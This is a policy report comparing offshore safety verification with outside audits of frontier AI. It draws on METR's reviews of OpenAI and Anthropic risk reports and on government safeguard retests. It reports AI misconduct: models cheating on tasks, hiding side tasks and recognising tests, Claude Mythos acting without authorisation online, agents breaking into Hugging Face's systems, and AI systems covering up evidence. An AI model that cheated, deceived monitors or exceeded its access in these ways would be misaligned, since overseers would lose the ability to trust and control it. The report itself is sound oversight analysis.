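OpenAI restricted what METR could recommend. Each recommendation had to improve how the tests drew out dangerous abilities, or add new tests. It also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and achievable within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. The time limit ruled out recommending a three-month laboratory trial, for example. Offshore law sets no such time limit on the remedies a verifier may recommend.

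METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. The table gives METR's count of how many OpenAI adopted.

| Subject | Recommended | Adopted | Declined or only partly adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full abilities | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 9 |

OpenAI put the number adopted at nine. It probably included an urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed.

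Several of the urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in written laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, so the result of this test alone might determine whether a new model counted as High.

| Urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|
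| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Moved to a corrected version, because the old one overestimated performance, and reran all the models | Adopted |
| Retrain the model on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added a set of artificial examples | Adopted |
| Show how biology and cyber results change when the model has more computing power to answer | Published this for one test | Adopted |
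| State what money, skill and data an attacker is assumed to have | Defined this in its paper | Adopted |
| Separate refusals from genuine inability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing | Adopted |
| Publish clear criteria for High capability, and justify the use of ProtocolQA | Explained what ProtocolQA measures but published no criteria | Partly addressed |

OpenAI adopted five of METR's six urgent recommendations but only three of the other eleven. METR judged this fairly generously, since it accepted a single graph where it had asked for results in both biology and cybersecurity. Still, OpenAI acted on most of the urgent recommendations before releasing a model it could not recall.

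The reasons for the refusals are harder to trace. OpenAI gave METR its reasons, but METR's summary does not repeat them or list the less urgent recommendations. METR refers readers to the model card for OpenAI's account of what it applied and why. From the summary alone, a reader cannot tell whether the four missing tests were impossible in 14 days or merely inconvenient. OpenAI may have rejected the recommendation on safeguards because its guidelines for reviewers covered safeguards in an earlier version but not in the final one.

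The dispute over criteria for High capability is the closest thing in this case to an offshore reservation. OpenAI told METR that it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised the point again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The offshore equivalent would be a verifier watching a fire pump run without knowing what flow the duty holder required.

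METR could publish its objection, but not the full history behind it. Its draft mentioned differences between OpenAI's early and published papers on this question, and OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because OpenAI treats early drafts as confidential. The edit did not change METR's conclusions, but it removed the kind of detail that offshore record keeping is meant to preserve: how a company's position changed after an outsider questioned it.

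### Why a written argument can be verified

METR's advice on gpt-oss concerned a testing method. METR has also reviewed Anthropic's written case that its models are safe enough to use, which is closer to what a verifier does. Unlike a test score, this kind of risk report commits the developer to particular claims about safety, because it sets out the claims, the evidence for each, and a conclusion that depends on them. A reviewer can then identify a claim that lacks support, the developer can amend or defend it, and the reviewer can record whether the amendment was enough.

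The practice began with a trial, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described as preparation for possible obligations under the company's safety policy. They argued that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published the same day, drew on both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

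In later reviews, METR considered whether Anthropic had clearly presented the evidence for each major claim, whether the reasoning held, and whether METR agreed with the claim. It graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A critical objection was one serious enough to make METR reject the report's main conclusion.

METR's reviewers mostly read Anthropic's descriptions of its monitoring, much as HSE's assessors read a safety case. This corresponds only to the document review in offshore verification, which also includes physical tests.

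### Two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report

On 11 February 2026, six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its sabotage risk report. The report covered eight ways the model could help cause a catastrophe, such as secretly weakening safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, or influencing decisions inside a government. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and sent it a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report and returned it on 3 March.

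On 12 March, METR published separate reviews of the two versions, both titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). One covers the draft of 11 February, and the other covers the revision. In its summary of the two reviews, METR (2026) recommended the review of the draft to readers, because it is based on the report as METR first received it. Readers can compare METR's ratings before and after Anthropic's changes because both reviews are public.

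| Anthropic's claim | METR on the 11 February version | METR on the 3 March version |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of the model's own | Significant issues; mostly agrees | Reasoning sufficient; agrees |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Reasoning sufficient; agrees | No change |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues; uncertain | No change |
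| The model's limits and the company's safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues; agrees | No change |
| The overall risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Significant issues; agrees | No change |

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant and six minor objections. One significant objection was that Anthropic had treated reinforcement learning as the main source of possible misalignment, although earlier stages of training could also cause it. The other was that the report should have explained more clearly what abilities a model would need to carry out sabotage, preferably as claims that tests could disprove.

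The most important disagreements remained. METR doubted that Anthropic's assessment was sensitive enough to detect a model that behaved well because it recognised the tests. METR's work had also revealed faults in the model's behaviour. While measuring time horizons, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it used different equipment and checks for the two models. METR thought that if Anthropic's assessment had missed these faults, it might have missed worse ones too. It also objected that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities apart from a small staff survey.

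METR dropped some objections because Anthropic answered them privately. In one case, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. An offshore verifier who learned that one pressure gauge was faulty would have similar doubts about the other gauges.

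All the changes METR lists between the two versions of the report concern Anthropic's claims and evidence. METR had also recommended changes to the safeguards. For example, it wanted Anthropic to extend its monitoring of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from 10% of activity to nearly all of it, and to have people check important reviews done by AI systems. Offshore, the duty holder would have to record its response to each recommendation. METR's comparison shows only which of its objections to the report Anthropic had answered.

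Anthropic appears to have taken up some of METR's wider concerns. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a detailed appendix on how the company monitors internal use and evaluates that monitoring. The report also lists, among its limitations, the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR had asked for more work on both subjects, but Anthropic may well have had other reasons to address them.

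None of this could have affected the release of Opus 4.6. METR also admitted that it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that Anthropic did not have when it decided to release the model.

### One survey in three documents

The staff survey shows how much patient follow-up can uncover. Anthropic's automated research tasks were no longer informative, so it asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic wrote in the sabotage report that none of them believed it could.

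METR noted in its first review that five employees had initially given a different answer. Three had thought it likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, and METR understood that all had changed their minds. METR called this a minor issue, but warned that the follow-up might have pressured people to revise their answers.

On 6 March METR began reviewing the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, which relied heavily on the same survey. This time Anthropic disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. An accurate summary would have been that 15 employees thought it unlikely and one had not answered. METR graded the error as a significant issue in its original review.

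The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) drops this objection because METR expected Anthropic to correct the count. It also drops a complaint that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of its description of the improvements. METR was reviewing changes it anticipated, and it committed to publishing another update if the public version differed in a way that affected its opinions. An offshore verifier may also close a finding based on a promised repair, but it would normally want to see the repair before recording it as done.

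METR's more serious objections to the survey remained in both versions:

- The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, which might have encouraged reassuring answers.
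- METR's earlier experiments on programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work.

METR also disputed the argument that the survey supported. Anthropic had reasoned that a model unable to fully automate AI research posed little risk from automated research. METR replied that models could speed up research dangerously even if people still chose its direction, for example if the models did all the programming, experiments and analysis. If so, even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would not have settled how much risk the model posed.

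METR still accepted that the risk was very low, partly because nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. Without that outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some objections as critical. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also recommended using earlier warning signs, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency.

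### The reviews of October and November 2026

METR kept its October review of the August risk report deliberately light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the extra evidence METR had used in the spring. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the result in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low. By then, METR had reached much the same verdict on three Anthropic documents in a row. It is reassuring that METR kept agreeing that the risk was low, but its repeated criticism of the reasoning suggests that Anthropic's ability to demonstrate safety has not kept pace with its claims.

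For the November review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data. It concluded that models in use on 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and published this view 113 days after that date. Anthropic had also revised the threshold, as the August risk report shows, and then judged its own models against the new version. An offshore verifier could comment on such a change if it were material to the safety case.

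METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. An honest developer and an honest evaluator could therefore read the same records and disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold. No law obliges Anthropic to respond publicly to METR's finding or to tell a regulator why it carried on.

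### Repairs and retests with the government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI follow up findings in a more practical way, at least for safeguards against misuse. Their testers try to get past a safeguard and send the developer a private report. The developer repairs the safeguard, and the testers try again.

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day of receiving the report. It also said the UK institute had sent more than a dozen reports on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI changed its systems in response to some of these reports, and the institute kept testing as the safeguards changed. The same month, Anthropic said a finding by government testers had led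 it to redesign part of a safeguard instead of blocking one technique.

These exchanges include several of the offshore steps: a written finding, a repair and a further examination. They work quickly because success is easy to define: the testers can no longer get past the safeguard. There is no equivalent retest for a disagreement about whether a model has hidden goals. Passing a retest shows only that the repair stopped the attacks the testers tried, and other attacks may still work.

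Most public evidence about repairs comes from developers, who have little reason to publicise a weakness they left open. Since the June 2026 order, CAISI has been unable to publish a report to correct them. An outsider can therefore learn that a company fixed two faults without knowing whether the testers reported two or ten.

A 2026 case shows that a problem can recur after a developer has documented it. On 4 August the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made over the previous month. Anthropic attributed this incident, and three others in tests run by another organisation, partly to poor operational security. It also blamed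 its models' tendency to reason their way to a convenient conclusion and their willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task, both of which it had described in earlier system cards.

Publishing those descriptions was commendable, but it did not stop the behaviour from recurring in a real system. If developers kept a list of known faults, with the fix for each, and gave it to every new evaluator, the evaluator could check whether earlier fixes had worked, as an offshore verifier does with clogged nozzles.

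### Outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

Evaluators have also begun to investigate accidents. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed METR to investigate the agents' behaviour and reasoning.

METR's investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. The data proved limited, and OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more of it and run further experiments. This counts in OpenAI's favour, since it could have held METR to the original plan and let it publish an inconclusive report. But OpenAI still decided how long the investigators stayed and what they saw, whereas HSE's inspectors could have returned without an invitation.

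Critics objected that METR had analysed the transcripts with the same AI model that was responsible for some of the bad behaviour. The volume of transcripts makes some use of AI hard to avoid, but if the model had been trying to hide its aims, it might have misled the investigators too. Using a different developer's model and having people check a sample would reduce this risk. In October, METR argued that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that companies should therefore protect the tools that record what agents do as critical security infrastructure, according to its updates page.

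In July, METR had set out what a thorough outside investigation should ask, what access it might need and how investigators should share the results. On 30 September its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate about the incident and similar patterns across the industry. An offshore verifier's findings rarely reach legislators so directly. Testimony informs legislators, who could change the law, but it does not oblige OpenAI to make any particular fix.

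The choice of investigator also influences which remedies are recommended. A United Nations scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the incident and treated it mainly as a failure of model alignment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the brief treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem and neglected ordinary corporate liability. Their criticism of the brief's scope is reasonable, since researchers who study only the agents' reasoning are likely to recommend changes to training and monitoring and less likely to ask which manager approved the test. But the two explanations are compatible, as Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows.

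Outside review can also help before the outsider has read anything, because an organization may find gaps while preparing its records. An offshore duty holder, for example, might find a missing certificate while getting ready for its verifier. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of models breaking into real systems and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. That case dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

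Companies can also change the accounts they give to government. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, criticised Anthropic for telling Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. According to the criticism, as Mowshowitz summarises it, Anthropic later backed away from that position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. If a rule like the offshore one on statements to the regulator had applied to the letter, Anthropic would have needed an outside assessment of the incidents before explaining them to Congress.

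### Whether a finding has changed a release

Outside findings have changed what developers do before a release. METR's advice altered the experiments on gpt-oss, and the government institutes' reports led to fixes. Evidence that a finding delayed or stopped a release is much weaker.

In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised Anthropic not to deploy it either publicly or inside the company. Anthropic released a later version that May and said it had fixed a fault in the one Apollo tested. But Anthropic was still training the model and would probably have replaced the early version anyway, so it is unclear how much difference the warning made.

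Two known delays are less clearly connected to outside reviewers. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the company's open-weight model, later released as gpt-oss, to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Outside reviewers contributed to the safety work on that model, but Altman did not attribute the delay to their findings. Amodei has cited the delay of Claude Mythos as one of several safety measures that cost Anthropic money. In Mowshowitz's list of those measures, Amodei does not credit an outside evaluator with prompting the delay.

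The lack of a clear case in which evaluators' findings delayed a release could mean that they have found nothing serious enough to justify a delay, that they arrive too late, or that companies delay releases without explaining why. A company that wanted credit for listening to its evaluators could easily publish the date it received a warning and the change it made as a result.

### Who would know if a developer ignored one

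Suppose an evaluator finds that a developer's monitoring misses a dangerous kind of behaviour and tells the developer, which releases the model without fixing the gap. The evaluator might not know that the gap remained, because a model's users cannot see the company's internal monitoring. If the evaluator did find out, its contract might prevent it from saying so.

If a developer goes ahead with a model despite an evaluator's concerns, the EU's AI Office has the best chance of finding out, because an official there could compare the evaluator's report with the developer's reasons for proceeding. The office would depend on the report being complete, and the public would not see the comparison. State rules on incident reporting would normally apply only after something had gone wrong.

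The developer's employees might also report a problem. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report certain dangers to the authorities. Staff of an outside evaluator are not the developer's employees, even when they work in its offices, so they may have less protection if they report a fault they found.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could provide a further check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trust has the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. METR reviewed parts of the report by agreement with the company. If the trust commissioned a review, the findings could go to people who did not decide on the release. The trust could also ask six months later what the company had done about them.

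## How well verification works offshore and how far it carries over to AI

Nobody knows how many accidents offshore verification has prevented. HSE funded a study that tried to compare the costs and benefits of verification with those of certification, by estimating what would have happened if certification had continued after 1996. According to HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, the researchers found too little cost data for a meaningful comparison and could not isolate the effect of verification from other influences. They relied instead on interviews with people with a stake in the system, which allowed only a subjective comparison. They used this comparison to recommend improvements to verification.

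Other changes in those years make it hard to isolate the effect of verification. Safety cases arrived shortly before it, and HSE had only recently taken over from the Department of Energy. Powell, then head of HSE's Offshore Division, recalled in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* (2008) that low oil prices in the 1990s had led companies to cut their offshore workforces and, as a result, their maintenance. Those cuts might have hidden a benefit from verification if equipment got worse after 1996, and safety cases might explain any improvement in safety.

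The accident record doesn't settle the matter either. Nawaz, Matellini and colleagues (2025), in *Lloyd's Register Next-Generation Verifiers*, point out that nobody has reported a major accident on Britain's continental shelf since 1992. They must mean disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha, because the legal definition also covers events that could have killed someone, and they mention five recent gas or oil leaks that might have led to a major accident. Even on the narrower meaning, luck could explain much of the record. If such a disaster would happen once every 20 years on average without verification, the chance of 25 years without one would still be about 29% (e^(−25/20)).

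Governments could avoid part of this problem with AI by collecting figures on incidents and evaluation costs before they make outside evaluation compulsory. A clear statistical answer would still be unlikely, because there are so few frontier developers. The better evidence about offshore verification comes from inspections of the equipment that verifiers had been examining.

### The inspections of 2004 to 2007

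Verification had been a legal requirement for about eight years when HSE began Key Programme 3, a three-year inspection programme, in 2004. HSE had become increasingly concerned about the condition of offshore equipment, and two people had died in 2002 as a direct result of equipment failures. Inspectors covered nearly 100 installations run by 33 duty holders. HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* describes how teams of three scored each topic red for a major failing, amber for an isolated failure or incomplete system, green for compliance and white if they had not tested it.

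Primary structures and the main oil and gas pipes and vessels were in reasonable condition. The worst problems included deluge systems and the doors and ventilation of temporary refuges, where people shelter from fire and smoke. Powell noted that all of these had been issues at the time of Piper Alpha.

Many performance standards were also too vague to test. Some companies used one standard for all their installations, even though the installations had different systems. Others set no pass mark, such as a maximum time for a valve to close, so managers onshore could not tell whether their critical elements met the standard. Without a pass mark, a verifier can do little more than confirm that someone carried out the test.

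Richardson and Bowker report that the review concluded that verification was not delivering the benefits its stakeholders expected. Powell wrote, more mildly, that companies needed to work better with verifiers and use their skills and knowledge to improve. The inspections covered the duty holders' equipment and maintenance, so a red score for a deluge system could mean either that the verifier had missed the fault or that the duty holder had ignored a correct report.

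The industry was slow to respond. In 2010, three years after the inspections ended, Step Change in Safety set up a group to write guidance, and the first *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide* followed. The guide recommended that each performance standard also cover interaction, meaning how one critical element depends on others. For example, a deluge system is useless if the gas detectors that trigger it have failed.

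Three years after the guide appeared, Richardson and Bowker were still finding weak standards. At least one duty holder had used its design standards unaltered for several years of operation, when it should have had operating standards that specify how to check that a pump, for example, still delivers what the design requires. In some cases verification was entirely separate from the performance standards, and the two consultants sometimes found it hard to obtain the standards at all when they visited installations. Their firm earns money by writing such documents, and they give no count of the problems, but their examples match what HSE's inspectors had found.

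### The same faults, year after year

Lloyd's Register, a verification company, keeps its findings in a database. Nawaz and colleagues, some of whom work there, took a random sample of these findings covering 20 installations, eight duty holders and ten individual verifiers between 2015 and 2019.

| Critical element | Verifiers' recommendations, 2015 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Heating, ventilation and air conditioning | 163 |
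| Deluge systems, including fire pumps | 132 |
| Temporary refuge doors | 42 |

Of the 132 recommendations on deluge systems, 28 concerned the fire pumps. The other 104 come to about one per installation per year, and they repeatedly covered the same nine kinds of failure, including blocked nozzles, corroded pipework and tests that fell short of the standard. About a third concerned poor record keeping or postponed maintenance. Lord Cullen's inquiry had found half the nozzles blocked in one module of Piper Alpha, where the operator took three years to recognise that the blockages needed a long-term solution.

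Ten verifiers working for different clients consistently found the same faults, which is to their credit, but their influence was limited. Duty holders could deal with each recommendation without fixing its cause. An operator could, for example, clean its nozzles every year without replacing the rusty pipes. The verifiers gave only one of their deluge recommendations the highest grade. Nawaz and colleagues think this may be because verifiers report offshore surveys and onshore audits separately, so nobody adds up a series of moderate findings. They suggest combining the two and giving a higher grade to any element that keeps failing.

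AI evaluators could easily copy that remedy by grading a repeated objection more severely than a new one. METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while objecting to the reasoning behind them, and some faults in Anthropic's models recurred after the company had described them.

Nawaz and colleagues also surveyed 30 verifiers. All but one said that duty holders had no influence over which areas they inspected or what they reported, and most said that cost and time did not affect their surveys. If these answers are accurate, an examiner can be paid by a company and remain independent of it, as Apollo Research's business model assumes. But verifiers have a reason to give these answers, because their employers sell independent verification. The verifiers' less flattering answers are more credible. Twenty-two of the 30 disagreed that verification companies use a comprehensive method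 to review performance standards, and the researchers found that they rely heavily on experience instead.

Later inspections found problems with the system itself as well as the equipment. Döerband, Boulakhrif and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Safe Operations*, report on a joint audit of drilling installations by regulators from six North Sea countries. They scored five of the eight installations on how well the duty holder managed its critical elements. Three were "poor" and two "broadly compliant". The individual findings correspond to several steps of the verification cycle:

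- One rig's list of critical elements left out the remote control panel for the choke, a valve that regulates flow from the well.
- A fire pump's performance standard required 180 cubic metres an hour, but the rig had no means of measuring the flow.
- No independent verifier had examined critical equipment that contractors had brought on board.
- A duty holder had put a rig back to work after a period out of use without reviewing its verification scheme.

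The regulators concluded that some duty holders had not yet fully understood and carried out these basic requirements. They visited only one or two installations in each country, so the audit cannot show how common the failures are.

The Chemical Engineer's *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices* reports that 30% of the 477 scores HSE gave operators in 2024 were poor or worse. These scores cover all inspection topics, not only verification. HSE also inspects high-hazard installations and poor performers more often, so the average operator is probably better than the figure suggests.

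### Hazards that verifiers did not connect to equipment

A verifier can test everything on the list of critical elements and still miss a hazard that the list doesn't cover. Potter and Holroyd describe pilot inspections that looked for this problem. They use the term "line of sight" for the connection that should run from the events that could start an accident, through the safety case and the critical elements, to the checks that the duty holder and verifier carry out.

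HSE assembled specialists from several disciplines to read an installation's safety case, verification scheme and verification reports. They looked for serious hazards specific to that installation, especially where the reasoning seemed incomplete or a recent change might have introduced a risk. After two meetings they usually settled on two or three issues. Inspectors visited the verifier and the duty holder onshore, and then the installation, and asked open questions to see whether the people responsible understood the barriers.

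Potter and Holroyd found that verifiers did not always have up-to-date information. Without it, a verifier cannot say whether the list of critical elements is complete, although commenting on that list is one of its main legal functions. They do not say how many verifiers had this problem, and inspectors deliberately chose cases where they expected weaknesses.

The loss of Interocean 2, a rig that sank under tow around the time of Piper Alpha, illustrates the danger. Engineers had assessed its stability using standard assumptions about damage from a ship collision, and a check against those assumptions would have found nothing wrong. Instead, the towline failed, seas washed over the deck, and shifting cargo sheared off vents leading to a very large central space.

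Evaluators of AI models face the same danger when they rely on a standard set of tests. They can learn little from good results on biology and hacking benchmarks about a risk that comes from how one company connects its agents to its own systems. HSE's method would suit AI well, because it starts with documents and needs only a small team. An evaluator could read a developer's risk report, pick the two or three weakest steps in the argument and question the staff responsible. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports already resemble the first half of this process.

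Nawaz and colleagues found that verifiers lack the wider view partly because duty holders seldom involve them in risk assessments or investigations. Hamish Tait of the verification company Bureau Veritas wrote in the trade magazine Offshore (2020) that operators and verifiers often work in isolation from each other. He argued that verification had hardly changed over 30 years, although pressures in old wells had fallen and equipment had decayed. Leading verification companies and HSE agreed in 2019 that verification would work better if it gave people and processes as much attention as equipment. METR already does some of this when it assesses whole companies, so the offshore industry can learn something about scope from AI evaluation.

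### Performance standards and models that recognise tests

An engineer can specify how much water a fire pump must deliver, but AI has few agreed performance standards. For example, nobody has settled how often a monitoring system must catch a misbehaving agent. Offshore law sets goals rather than numbers and requires the duty holder to write the standard for each installation. An AI developer could likewise start writing its own standards without waiting for an international agreement.

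Suppose a developer's standard requires its monitoring to catch at least 95% of attempts by an agent to switch off its own activity log. An evaluator stages 59 such attempts, and the system catches them all. A system with a true catch rate below 95% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.95^59 is about 0.049), so the evaluator can be fairly confident that the system meets the standard. To allow one miss with the same confidence, the evaluator would have to plan 93 attempts. The result would apply only to attempts like the staged ones, and a clever agent might try something else. In its progress report for late 2025, METR said it was developing ways to measure how effective automated monitors are, which should make such standards easier to write.

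The inspections of 2004 to 2007 showed a risk of this approach, since companies that wrote their own standards often wrote vague ones. A developer could likewise choose a catch rate it knew it could achieve, so outside assessors need to be able to challenge the number as well as test against it. Some safety claims may also be impossible to state as a testable target. For example, nobody knows what test result would establish that a model has no hidden goals.

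Evaluation awareness makes such claims even harder to check. Offshore verification already covers software, but a verifier can compare a shutdown program with a specification of what it should do in each situation. An AI model has no equivalent document, because developers train it instead of writing out its behaviour.

Verifying the safeguards around the model would be more useful. An evaluator can check whether an agent's permissions stop it from reaching the internet, and whether the logs record what it does, without knowing the agent's goals. Offshore verifiers similarly test a deluge system without having to predict a fire. The approach is limited because some monitors are themselves AI models, and a safeguard that contains today's agents may not contain more capable ones.

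### Keeping up with new models

Offshore platforms stand for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months, so an evaluator that tried to verify every model from the beginning would soon fall behind. METR published nine reports on individual models in 2025, six of them in the 75 days from 31 January to 16 April. In the first nine months of 2026, as it turned to assessing whole companies, it published two such reports.

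Many safeguards change more slowly than the models themselves. A company may use the same monitoring system, access controls and incident procedures for several successive models. An evaluator could examine these regularly and, when a new model arrives, check only whether it invalidates the earlier findings. A more capable model may well invalidate them, just as the pressure from a new well might exceed what a platform's valves can withstand.

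This depends on the developer telling the evaluator about changes. The 2023 audit suggests that offshore companies sometimes forget to report changes, even though their industry moves slowly and the law requires them to report. A rig returning from storage is also a far more obvious change than an update to a model that keeps the same name.

### Finding enough competent people

An insider's account in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build benchmarks fast enough, answer developers' safety claims, and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request.

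Offshore inspection also began before the science was ready. Potter and Holroyd recall that when certification started in 1971, designers were using methods from the Gulf of Mexico without properly understanding how the North Sea differed. Too many structures suffered fatigue failures, in which repeated stress from waves cracks the metal. The government then produced guidance with designers, operators and the Certifying Authorities, and paid contractors for the research behind it. Certification went ahead while this work was under way. A shortage of expertise is therefore a poor reason to postpone AI evaluation altogether, but it does justify government funding for research on evaluation methods.

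The mature offshore market is small too. Mergers and competition have reduced the six Certifying Authorities to four main verifiers of operating installations. A duty holder that falls out with one has only three other large firms to choose from, and a problem that one firm overlooks could go unnoticed on many installations. But concentration also makes shared faults easier to find. Because more than 25 duty holders have used Lloyd's Register's software, its researchers could see the same deluge faults recurring across eight companies. An evaluator that works with several AI developers could find common weaknesses in the same way, if its confidentiality agreements let it compare developers.

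Verification companies are trying to use their experts more selectively. In 2020 Bureau Veritas began a pilot in which verifiers agree each year with the duty holder which areas are high risk and which are low risk. The verifiers then concentrate on the areas of highest risk and check the low-risk areas remotely. AI evaluators could save time in the same way, but a developer could persuade its evaluator to classify an awkward subject as low risk.

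### Trade secrets

Developers worry that evaluators will leak model designs or ways to misuse the models. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, METR accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security. It asks companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, protect whistleblowers and publish their policies for deciding when to train stronger models, but not to share everything.

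This worry is a better reason not to publish an evaluator's evidence than to withhold it from the evaluator. Offshore verifiers read confidential designs and their reports remain private, so verification is compatible with secrecy. METR used a similar arrangement for its Frontier Risk Report, writing a private report for each company as well as the public one, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

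Secrecy is easier to accept offshore because HSE's inspectors can read what the public cannot. Where no regulator reads an AI evaluator's private report, the public version is the only check on the company, so each redaction matters more. Developers could make up for some of what redactions hide by letting evaluators pool anonymous results. The offshore industry voluntarily reports verifiers' findings in aggregate, and Lloyd's Register published its figures without naming a client. A table of how often evaluators defeated each type of safeguard across the AI industry would reveal few secrets.

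### The missing regulator

The offshore evidence weakens the case that AI evaluators can be effective without a regulator. Verifiers reported blocked nozzles for years, but the problem kept recurring. HSE tells its inspectors to take enforcement action over significant deficiencies in a verification scheme, and even this has not solved the problem. An evaluator without a regulator's backing would probably have less effect on a reluctant company.

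The EU has a regulator that can act on evaluators' findings, but Britain and the United States have no comparable regulator for frontier models. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by the end of December 2026 will report to the companies' own boards. Verification has spread beyond the British offshore industry, but other governments have required it by law. WorkSafe New Zealand, for example, applies it to major hazard facilities as well as petroleum installations, under two sets of regulations from 2016.

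Customers could supply some of the missing pressure. In the inspections of 2004 to 2007, mobile drilling rigs did better than fixed platforms in most respects, though not in maintaining critical elements. Powell suggested that this might be partly because oil companies audited the rigs extensively before and during the hire, and because rig owners lost money whenever equipment failed. A bank or hospital buying an AI system could make a recent outside evaluation a condition of the contract. That would help most with faults that harm the customer, and less with dangers that fall mainly on others, such as a model helping someone make a weapon.

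### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Offshore law does not settle how much confidence an examination deserves. In a January 2026 paper on frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues address this question by defining four levels of confidence. They propose the lowest, a time-limited audit, as a baseline for frontier developers, and the second, which requires deeper access, as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The highest would involve continuous verification.

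Such a scale would have made several disputes described in this report easier to follow. Readers would know not to treat a result as a full audit if they saw that the evaluator had spent three days on the model and relied on the developer's account of its safeguards. The offshore industry could use a similar scale, because a verifier may witness a fire pump test or only read the record of one, and both count as verification if the scheme allows them.

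The proposal also covers governance, which offshore verification does not. Its higher levels would include the continuing examination that short tests before release lack. But even a high assurance level would not oblige a company to act on an audit's findings. The company could receive a damaging report and carry on as before unless a law or contract required it to respond. A high level would not guarantee a complete list of hazards either, since auditors can examine the wrong things thoroughly.

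### METR's proposal on loss of control

METR's 2026 proposal is narrower and more practical. It sets out what the public needs to know about the risk of losing control of AI inside the companies that develop it, and how developers could work with METR to produce and share the evidence. Each of its three parts has a rough offshore counterpart.

| Part of METR's proposal | What METR would analyse | Closest offshore counterpart |
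|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A developer's internal incidents, and whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment | Looking for the cause of repeated equipment faults |
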